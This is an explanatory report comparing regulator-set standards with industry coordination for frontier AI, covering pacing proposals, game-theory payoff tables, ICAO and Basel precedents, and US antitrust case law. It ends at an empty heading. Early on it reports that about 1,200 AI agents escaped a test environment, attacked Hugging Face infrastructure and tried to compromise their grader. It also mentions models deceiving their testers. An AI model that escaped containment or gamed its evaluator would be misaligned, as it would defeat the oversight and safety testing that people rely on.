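# Regulator-set technical standards for frontier AI compared with industry coordination

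## What is being compared, and why did it become a live dispute in 2026?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few firms that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These firms compete, so one that takes costly precautions alone risks losing ground to rivals that skip them. There are two broad ways to get them all to take the same precautions. A regulator can set a technical standard and require every firm to meet it, or the firms can agree on precautions among themselves without a legal mandate, which is called industry coordination. Most older industries use a mixture of both.

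The choice became a public dispute in frontier AI in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow down, partly by agreement with one another. He also asked the US government for some relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Several critics answered that public authorities should make the rules, which would leave the firms much less to agree on.

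### What a standard is, and what makes it binding

A technical standard is a written specification of what a product, test or process must achieve or contain, precise enough for someone to check compliance. "Models must be safe" is too vague to check. "A model must refuse 99 of every 100 requests in a fixed set of cyberattack prompts" can be checked, whether or not it is good policy. Any number this precise looks a little arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, compared numerical thresholds in AI policy to speed limits, which governments set even though nobody can say why a limit should be 65 miles per hour and not 66.

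Who drafts a standard and who makes it binding are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A standard is binding if the law obliges firms to meet it, whoever wrote it. A committee of industry engineers can draft a specification for ladders, which gains the force of law when a regulator cites it in a regulation. A government department can draft a specification with its own staff and publish it as advice, which no firm has to follow. Objecting to companies writing the rules is therefore different from objecting to companies choosing whether to obey them, and much of the argument in 2026 shifted from one objection to the other.

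Bank supervision shows why the second question matters. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he compares them to the supervisors who sit alongside employees at some banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in may have the same access as a bank supervisor, but has no power to make the company act on a bad finding.

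Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A design standard specifies how something must be built, such as by requiring a guard rail of a stated height on every raised platform. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, but a builder with a better idea can't use it. A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a car travelling at a given speed must stop within a given distance, but the carmaker may use any brakes. This approach requires the regulator to have a test everyone trusts. A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and document its own risk procedures. A food factory, for instance, must have a hazard plan that states where contamination could enter and how staff will catch it. The regulator needs to know less about the factory but has to trust it more.

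All three kinds of standard appear in the AI debate. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) recommends certified containment for the environments where developers test their models, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Both are close to design standards. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes a rule closer to a performance standard, under which a developer whose model can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate must obtain specified safety certifications before going further. A duty to assess and document a model's risks before release is management-based.

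### How far industry coordination can go

In the lightest form of industry coordination, a firm that catches criminals using its model to write malicious software warns its rivals. Firms can go further by reporting incidents to one another, agreeing on how to test for a dangerous capability, or adopting common safety standards. A stronger form is an agreement that no firm will proceed past a given capability until certain safeguards are in place. Holland & Knight list three more things that firms could jointly limit: the computing power used to train a model, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The strongest form is a pacing agreement, in which competitors agree to slow or pause development or release.

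These activities carry very different legal risks. Experts cited by The Indian Express pointed to a past statement from US antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. A court could, however, see a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output.

The idea that the firms should coordinate and the worry that the law stops them both predate Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposed that the laboratories cooperate to avoid a race to the bottom, and reported concern inside them about antitrust scrutiny. An article in Lawfare added that the mere perception that enforcers might bring a case can deter a cautious company. In June 2026 Nicholas Felstead asked in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) whether antitrust law would block the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.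 A month later employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter saying that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which he believes has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer of 2026. The second was a well-documented incident that July. During a test of hacking ability, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment meant to hold them. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more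 capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He calls this "pacing" and does not mean a halt to training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks current models can teach them much more, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

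The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of third-party evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
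3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Il Foglio distinguishes Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators from the other steps on this list, which are demands that would also bind its competitors. The commitment is a credible signal because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and freedom of action.

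The second step raises the antitrust problem, and accounts of what the firms asked for differ. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei asked Washington for "a narrow waiver" that would cover only some discussions of safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request, and it draws the sharpest criticism.

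Amodei proposed coordination alongside law, not as a substitute for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile piece, quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it covers even the unwilling. But laws take a long time to pass and AI moves quickly, so he argues that companies should set standards in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In November he moved further towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. It also reworded the second step, which in September had called for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law stood in the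 way, so that democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether binding rules are desirable than about what should happen, and how far to trust the firms, until those rules exist.

### The replies

OpenAI, Amodei's largest rival, agreed with him about pacing but disagreed about the need for an antitrust waiver. On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators too. The next day he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust waiver before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three needed no waiver to talk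 about it.

That may well be right about talking, but it leaves open whether the companies could lawfully agree on pace, and that question reached a court within days. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark about not waiting. The allegation doesn't show that such an agreement would be illegal, but it does suggest that the fear of litigation had some basis.

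Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US antitrust law. At Georgetown University, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies come to Washington for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He did not name Anthropic, and he stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He argued that regulation protects incumbents from new challengers by raising barriers to entry, and that the exemption would then spare them from competing with one another.

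This objection applies to binding standards as well as private pacts, because some critics see a public standard as another way to build the cartel. The American Conservative argues that only established, wealthy firms could bear the burden of the rules Amodei wants. David Sacks, a technology investor and prominent opponent of AI regulation, had already attacked the idea of a public regulator in August. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China. Fortune (2026), which reported his remarks, said he was offering a false choice.

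Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, called the proposal the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. He argued that if AI is as consequential as they say, its rules cannot be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Unlike Sacks, he objects to who would write the rules, so his objection would be much weaker if a public body drafted them and smaller firms had a say.

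Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, makes the fullest case for public authority. She wrote after President Trump, having just secured a voluntary accord with AI executives, promised "tremendous self-regulation" at a White House lunch. She argues that the executives talk as if no laws applied to them, although product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already do, and that enforcers should use those laws immediately. She says Congress should then consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up the largest AI companies. She cites Meta as a warning against self-regulation. Later jury trials revealed that Meta, which set up its own oversight schemes from about 2018, was at the same time concealing evidence that its products harmed children and teenagers.

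The Meta example concerns one company policing itself, so it is better evidence about motives than about whether rivals can hold each other to an agreement. Khan's account of Washington also unintentionally supports Amodei's impatience. She writes that popular bipartisan bills fail to get a vote, that judges regularly veto economic regulation, and that the executive branch has stopped enforcing the law against the wealthy. She concludes that the country must repair its government, and that handing regulation to the companies would be a clear mistake. But if she is right about the government, the binding rules she wants could be years away.

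Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, distrusts even the new regulator. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she objects to what she says the industry wants: immunity from the laws against collusion, a federal agency for AI alone, and the displacement of state law. She would rely first on liability. She argues that a company that may have to pay for a catastrophe must disclose that risk before it sells shares to the public, and that investors will then refuse to fund the product, so the company will not build it. She also wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to be able to sue, so that others can still enforce the law if the industry captures the federal regulator. Collusion would weaken both liability and enforcement, she argues, and companies can share safety information without it.

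Teachout's financial mechanism was not visibly working that September. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive warned of disaster. Investors may doubt the warnings, or doubt that a court would ever make the company pay in full. Teachout's history of other industries is more persuasive. She notes that liability suits made cars safer and also led to disclosures that helped bring about specific rules, such as seat-belt requirements. Lawsuits and technical standards work together in that history, and she wants additional safety laws too.

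Even some of the harshest critics would let the firms meet. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also set out how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

### If the law sets the floor

The strongest case for public rules is that if the law sets the safety floor, firms need no agreement to maintain it. Suppose every developer would spend two more months testing a model if its rivals did the same. Under a pact, each firm would rely on its rivals' promises, whereas under a binding standard it would know that a rival who skipped the tests was breaking the law and would be penalized. Firms wouldn't have to talk to competitors, so they wouldn't need a waiver, and even a firm that never wanted the tests would have to run them. But this argument covers only what the law requires. Firms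 might still want to agree to go more slowly than that, unless legislators write the pace itself into the standard, as Amodei proposed in November.

There are doubts about the coverage, speed and expertise of regulator-set standards. A national standard binds only the firms that the nation's courts can reach, and Chinese companies already build models close to the frontier. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States alone paused, Chinese models would catch up and the danger might come from them instead. An agreement among American firms has the same gap, so limited coverage favours private coordination only where companies can make cross-border agreements that governments cannot.

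Amodei himself doubts that political institutions can move quickly enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Even after a law passes, LawAI expects that regulators will have to revise the numbers in it as the technology advances.

The people who best understand the newest models mostly work for the companies that build them. Amodei assumes this in his plan, which gives evaluators the same access as an employee because they could not verify enough from outside. A regulator needs that knowledge too, but if it gets it by letting the companies' staff draft the public standard, Gomez's objection to rules written by a few large firms also applies to that standard.

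## Which coordination problems can a binding standard solve?

A legal minimum can replace an agreement among firms only if it changes whatever makes them skimp on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) traces the problem to competition. Safety work takes time and money that a company could use to get ahead, and coming first is usually worth more than coming second. When one company cuts back on testing to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut back too. Once they all have, they are in about the same order as before, but each is building a riskier system than it would have liked. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

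Drug companies also profit from speed, but they mostly don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for failures. They concede that their argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage, and that by some accounts latecomers often do better.

Some problems of this kind are better left unsolved. A price war, for example, leaves companies worse off than a truce would, but it benefits their customers. The paper proposes a truce only over safety work, with the companies still competing on research and products.

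### The race as a game

The table below uses invented numbers. Two firms each decide whether to take care or cut their safety work. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's earnings and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B takes care | Firm B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A cuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A earns 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by taking care and 2 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, so cutting corners is A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore cut corners and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had taken care. Askell and colleagues define a less severe problem, in which a firm need only prefer to cut corners given what it expects the others to do.

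The difference affects whether a promise can change what a firm does. Suppose A thinks B will take care with probability q. A's average payoff is then 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from taking care and 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from cutting. Cutting earns 1 more whatever q is, so A will cut even if it trusts B completely.

If the lone cutter earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would hurt the cutter along with everyone else, then cutting earns 2 + 0.5q, and taking care is the better choice when q is above two-thirds. This game is a stag hunt, in which the firms need reassurance more than punishment. An audit they all trusted might be enough, even without a law behind it.

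It isn't clear which game the frontier companies are playing. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards, and that its pause in training and evaluation that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A firm that stops alone and then asks about its rivals looks more like a player in the stag hunt, though after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. Repeated play also encourages cooperation, because a firm that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances quickly enough, the race may be closer to a single round, with little chance to retaliate.

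A binding standard can work even in the harsher game, because it doesn't depend on trust. Suppose a regulator has probability p of catching a firm that cuts, and fines it F if caught. The average fine for cutting is then pF. Against a careful rival, A earns 4 − pF by cutting and 3 by taking care. Against a rival that cuts, A earns 2 − pF by cutting and 1 by taking care. In both cases, taking care is better if pF is more than 1. If the regulator catches one cutter in four (p = 0.25), the fine must be more than 4, the amount a lone cutter earns before any fine. If it catches one in ten, the fine must be more than 10.

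### What has to be true for the fine to work

A binding standard deters firms from cutting corners only if an inspector can tell them apart from careful firms. Suppose the standard is so vague that the inspector fines careful firms with probability 0.15 and firms that cut corners with probability 0.25. Cutting corners then raises a firm's risk of being fined by only 0.10, so the fine must be more than 10 to deter it. A fine just above 4 was enough when careful firms were never fined. If the inspector can't tell the two kinds of firm apart at all, no fine is large enough to deter cutting corners.

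In 2026, a US executive order set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, over security fears. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model released. He expected officials to keep refusing releases until some standard existed. The government had plenty of power over the companies in this episode, but a company that wanted to comply had no way to know which precautions would count.

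The regulator also has to catch violations. Askell and colleagues point out that even people who understand a system's technical details may struggle to measure its safety, and that a regulator who can't judge the risk may be too strict or too lax. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would raise the chance of detection, p, but would leave the penalty, F, at zero apart from any damage a bad report did to the company's reputation.

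The penalty must also be large relative to the gain from cutting corners. If a firm that cut corners alone earned 7 instead of 4, a fine at the same one-in-four odds would have to exceed 16 to keep a firm careful when its rival is careful. The temptation is probably strongest when the leaders are close together, as Askell and colleagues note, because a small saving in time can then change who is ahead. Raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm adds no further deterrence.

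A regulator can get around that limit by removing the gain itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that the two leading companies differ on whether to allow this. Under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic's proposal, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

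In the illustration, a firm whose release is blocked loses the 4 or 2 it would have earned, so blocking acts like a fine of that size. Blocking makes care the better choice in every case only if the regulator catches more than half of the firms that cut corners. Occasional inspections may never catch that many, but a test that every model must pass before release could.

### Which jobs the standard takes over

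The common safety floor is the easiest case. Here a binding standard replaces coordination, though the firms may still lobby over what it contains.

Slowing or pausing development is harder to hand over to a regulator, but private appeals have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to each laboratory's lack of confidence that the others would follow.

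He also describes a more developed scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and brought it within agreed limits. A legislature could write every step into law, and a legally required pause would pose a much smaller antitrust problem than one the firms agreed on.

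A law requiring a pause is hard to write because it has to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A regulator could not enforce a rule with those gaps, and the companies could not reliably hold one another to it either. Even a complete rule covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, so a pause in response to a newly discovered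 danger would have to come from an emergency power or from the firms themselves.

The law can't require anyone to use shared test methods until those methods exist. A binding standard gives firms a reason to finish developing them, but someone still has to find out which tests predict dangerous behaviour. Much of that work already happens in joint bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the company's part in the artificial intelligence committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It also describes Appia, which aims to make risk practices compatible across companies and countries.

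A standard likewise supports the exchange of threat and incident information but does not replace it. The law can require companies to report serious incidents and can define "serious" so that their reports are comparable. It is less suited to urgent calls between security teams during an attack. Penalties can also discourage reporting, since a company that expects a fine for what it reports will report as little as it can. To ease this problem in US aviation, NASA rather than the regulator collects pilots' confidential reports, and the regulator waives penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

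A regulator can largely replace mutual verification, at least among the firms it oversees. Under a private pact, each company has to verify that its rivals have really stopped work or run the tests, which may require seeing their most valuable secrets. A public inspector can examine every company's secrets without revealing them to the others, so the companies have to trust the inspector but not each other.

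A binding standard doesn't solve the coordination problem for care beyond what it requires. Suppose the game has a third choice, "extra care", which goes beyond the standard. Both firms would be better off if both chose it, but each gains by leaving it to the other. A firm that only meets the standard pays no fine, so the original problem returns at a higher level of care. The regulator can raise the standard, but until it does, extra care depends on conscience, reputation, fear of lawsuits or an agreement among the firms.

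### A developer abroad

In the table, each firm starts with a payoff of 3. Cutting corners raises a firm's own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2. Suppose a third developer, Firm C, joins the race, and each firm that cuts corners lowers the payoff of both others by 2. If all three take care, each gets 3. If all three cut corners, each gains 1 and loses 4, ending with 0.

Firms A and B now face a fine with pF above 1, while C is in a country the regulator can't reach. C still earns more by cutting, so it cuts and earns 4. The fine keeps A and B careful, but they earn only 1 each, down from 3 when the standard covered everyone.

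People can draw opposite conclusions about national rules from this result. The standard raises the payoffs of A and B from 0 to 1, which is a reason to keep it, but it raises C's from 0 to 4. A government that cares mostly about its lead over a foreign rival will want to scrap the standard, even though its own firms would earn less. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that make cooperation harder. That focus may be warranted for a military technology, and officials who worry about China often see AI as one.

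The gap also gives firms that the law does cover a reason to move. If A moves to C's country and cuts, it earns 2 instead of 1, so it will go if moving costs it less than 1. Askell and colleagues think AI companies can generally relocate easily, and that national rules could therefore lead countries to compete for them by weakening regulation. That may have been truer in 2019, since a company that now depends on huge data centres and government customers has more to leave behind.

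### OpenAI's international standards

OpenAI proposed a partial answer on 21 September 2026, when it asked the United States to lead other countries in developing shared technical standards for frontier models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI argued that governments struggle to compare risks that cross borders when countries have different tests, reporting duties and definitions of an incident.

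The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for AI evaluation and voluntary standards. It would draw on AI safety institutes in countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research inside a company AI systems do without people
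- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

An OpenAI official told Curi (2026) that the company wanted the incident standards to cover failures in testing as well as those after release (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). OpenAI argued that a common protocol of this kind would have helped in handling the Hugging Face attack, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

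These standards would not be binding. OpenAI wrote that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether and how to bring them into its own law. In the United States, though, the company had urged Congress less than two weeks earlier to require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced systems, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

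In the game, the international plan would help supply a checkable standard and make cheating easier to detect, but it includes no fine. Firm C would learn exactly how its practices compare with everyone else's and would still earn 4 by cutting. For that to change, C's own government would have to adopt the standard, or someone else would have to penalize C for ignoring it.

An earlier version of the idea did include an incentive. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Losing access to American models could be a serious penalty for a country that has no models of its own, but it would matter much less to China, which has its own.

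American leadership may itself discourage China from taking part. Exame reported that Chinese state media had called Amodei's September proposal a disguised attempt to hold back the country's technology. That month, over the weekend before OpenAI published its plan, the US Treasury Secretary and China's Vice Premier discussed a narrower arrangement, in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Curi.

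### How aviation and banking do it

OpenAI pointed to aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards while keeping their national authority. The two fields differ in how serious the consequences are for a country that falls short of the standards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts civil aviation standards through a council of 36 member states. Its more than 190 members are expected to apply the standards through their own laws and must notify ICAO where their practice differs. National authorities certify their own airlines and aircraft, and ICAO audits those authorities.

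ICAO can't fine a state that fails an audit, but other states can penalise it. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges them to recognise a country's certificates only if that country's requirements meet the international minimum. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes its own assessments. If it finds that a country's aviation authority falls below ICAO standards, that country's airlines can't add new services to the United States. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, after ICAO auditors had found serious failings there.

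The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has less control over its members. They are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, who agree on rules such as how much capital a bank must have to absorb its losses. The rules have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law. National supervisors then check the banks, and the members review one another's laws and publish grades. In 2014 the reviewers found the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but no formal sanction followed. Both the EU and the United States later missed the agreed starting date of January 2023 for the last part of the Basel III rules.

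Banking has a version of the aviation penalty, since the Federal Reserve can refuse to let a foreign bank open a US branch if the bank's home supervisor does not oversee the whole group properly. But US regulators were not going to shut every European bank out of New York over a disputed capital rule. The EU was not in the weak position of Thailand, whose airlines needed foreign airports more than those airports needed their business. An AI standard enforced this way would probably bind small countries first and China last.

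### Access to the market

A large jurisdiction can require any model sold there to meet its standard, wherever the company is based, without waiting for an international body. For Firm C, a sales ban is a penalty like any other. If C would lose more from the ban than the 1 it gains by cutting, and the regulator is sure to notice, C will take care.

A binding standard sometimes spreads well beyond the jurisdiction that set it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after EU rules that foreign companies follow worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Precautions during training could spread this way, since training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. Safeguards added at release are easier to confine to one place, because a company can switch on a filter only for European users.

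Control over market access gives a regulator much less influence over a model that its developer never sells. For example, a company pursuing recursive self-improvement could keep its best system for internal use and have it help build the next one. The regulator could make sales of the company's other products depend on its conduct in the lab, much as US drug regulators inspect foreign factories and can block imports from those that fail. This works as long as the company still wants to sell something abroad and its government lets the inspectors in.

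Military use is even harder to regulate with a binding standard. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An army that builds a model for itself has no foreign customers to lose, and it is unlikely to let another country's regulator inspect the model unless its government has agreed to inspections by treaty.

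## What does antitrust law let AI firms agree on, and what changes when the state sets the rule?

Firms can agree on matters that a binding standard leaves open, but only within the limits of antitrust law. The main US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a laboratory that slows down on its own does not break section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow and they do. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that firms don't conspire merely by behaving alike. That case concerned telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories.

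Read literally, section 1 would outlaw nearly every contract, since a mill that promises its steel to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements among competitors without hearing any justification. This rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

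If three AI developers agreed to each release no more than one model a year, they would be restricting output, and under the per se rule a judge would not ask whether the models were dangerous. Courts have made exceptions to this rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some restraints. The NCAA still lost under that test. AI developers would find this exception harder to use because each can build a model without its rivals' help.

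The Justice Department and the FTC enforce the Act, and the department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the damages. A federal promise not to sue therefore removes only part of a firm's risk.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so an industry could not avoid the Sherman Act by arguing that competition in its field was unsafe.

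The argument for a pacing agreement closely resembles the one the engineers lost. Both hold that rivalry makes firms skimp on safety and that the public bears the risk. Felstead thinks a court might see AI differently, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the distinction would have to rest mainly on the scale of the harm.

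Courts have treated product standards much more leniently. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, points to *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer sued the National Sanitation Foundation for refusing to approve its commercial refrigerator. The foundation had published objective construction requirements, which states could also use in their own safety rules. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to show either discrimination against it or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable" as a whole, and it could show neither. Refrigerator makers who met the standard could still sell as many units as they liked at any price, whereas the engineers had agreed not to compete on price at all.

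Standards bodies lose this tolerance when members use them against a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by four votes, and the Supreme Court let the antitrust verdict against the steel side stand.

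In *Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with one manufacturer used their positions in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to obtain an official letter suggesting that a competitor's boiler safety device was unsafe. Salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society itself liable, though it had gained nothing from the scheme. An AI standards body could face the same liability, so it would have reason to monitor its committees.

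### From threat data to a pacing agreement

Technical information about attacks is the safest thing for AI firms to share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant material such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it, not prices, output or business plans.

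Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. It let the Act lapse in the autumn of 2025, then revived it for only months at a time, so companies can't treat the exemption as permanent. It is also unclear whether the Act covers safety problems that may not count as cybersecurity threats, such as the discovery that a model has learned to deceive its testers.

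Joint testing also has some statutory protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 would probably cover laboratories that jointly design attacks on their own models to find weaknesses. The Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The danger is that an engineer who examines a rival's unreleased model may learn what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and her employer could use both facts to compete less hard. Using an outside tester who reports only the safety results would reduce that danger.

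Common safety thresholds are harder to judge. Suppose several firms adopt a standard under which any model that can design a dangerous virus must have certain safeguards before release. This looks like the refrigerator standard in *Eliason* if the test is objective, outsiders can help write it, and each firm decides for itself when to release. But if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards, the firms have agreed not to release such models at all, and a judge would probably recognize the standard as an agreement to pause.

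Firms can also face antitrust claims over how they enforce a threshold. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other AI developers. If they jointly refused to serve a developer that had not met the threshold, that developer could sue them for a boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a similar claim by a manufacturer after a trade association declined to approve its gas burner and gas companies refused to supply gas for it. The 1993 Act offers firms limited help, because its provisions on standards protect the standards body, not the companies on its committees.

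A pacing agreement is at the far end of the scale. Hovenkamp thinks courts are unlikely to accept a bare agreement to restrain innovation, although he allows that they might if the threat were powerful enough. He also doubts that firms left to themselves would choose the right pace. He argues that they would choose the most profitable level of innovation, which is almost certainly well below the best level for the public.

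*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* describes a narrow way to avoid the per se rule. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated the standards of learned professions more leniently, so a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, might be able to forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The rule must not directly affect price or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge an engineer's work. The paper claims only that lawyers could plausibly argue for the rule of reason, and does not address whether the ban would survive it. A ban that kept finished models off the market might fail the output condition.

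### The pausing scheme

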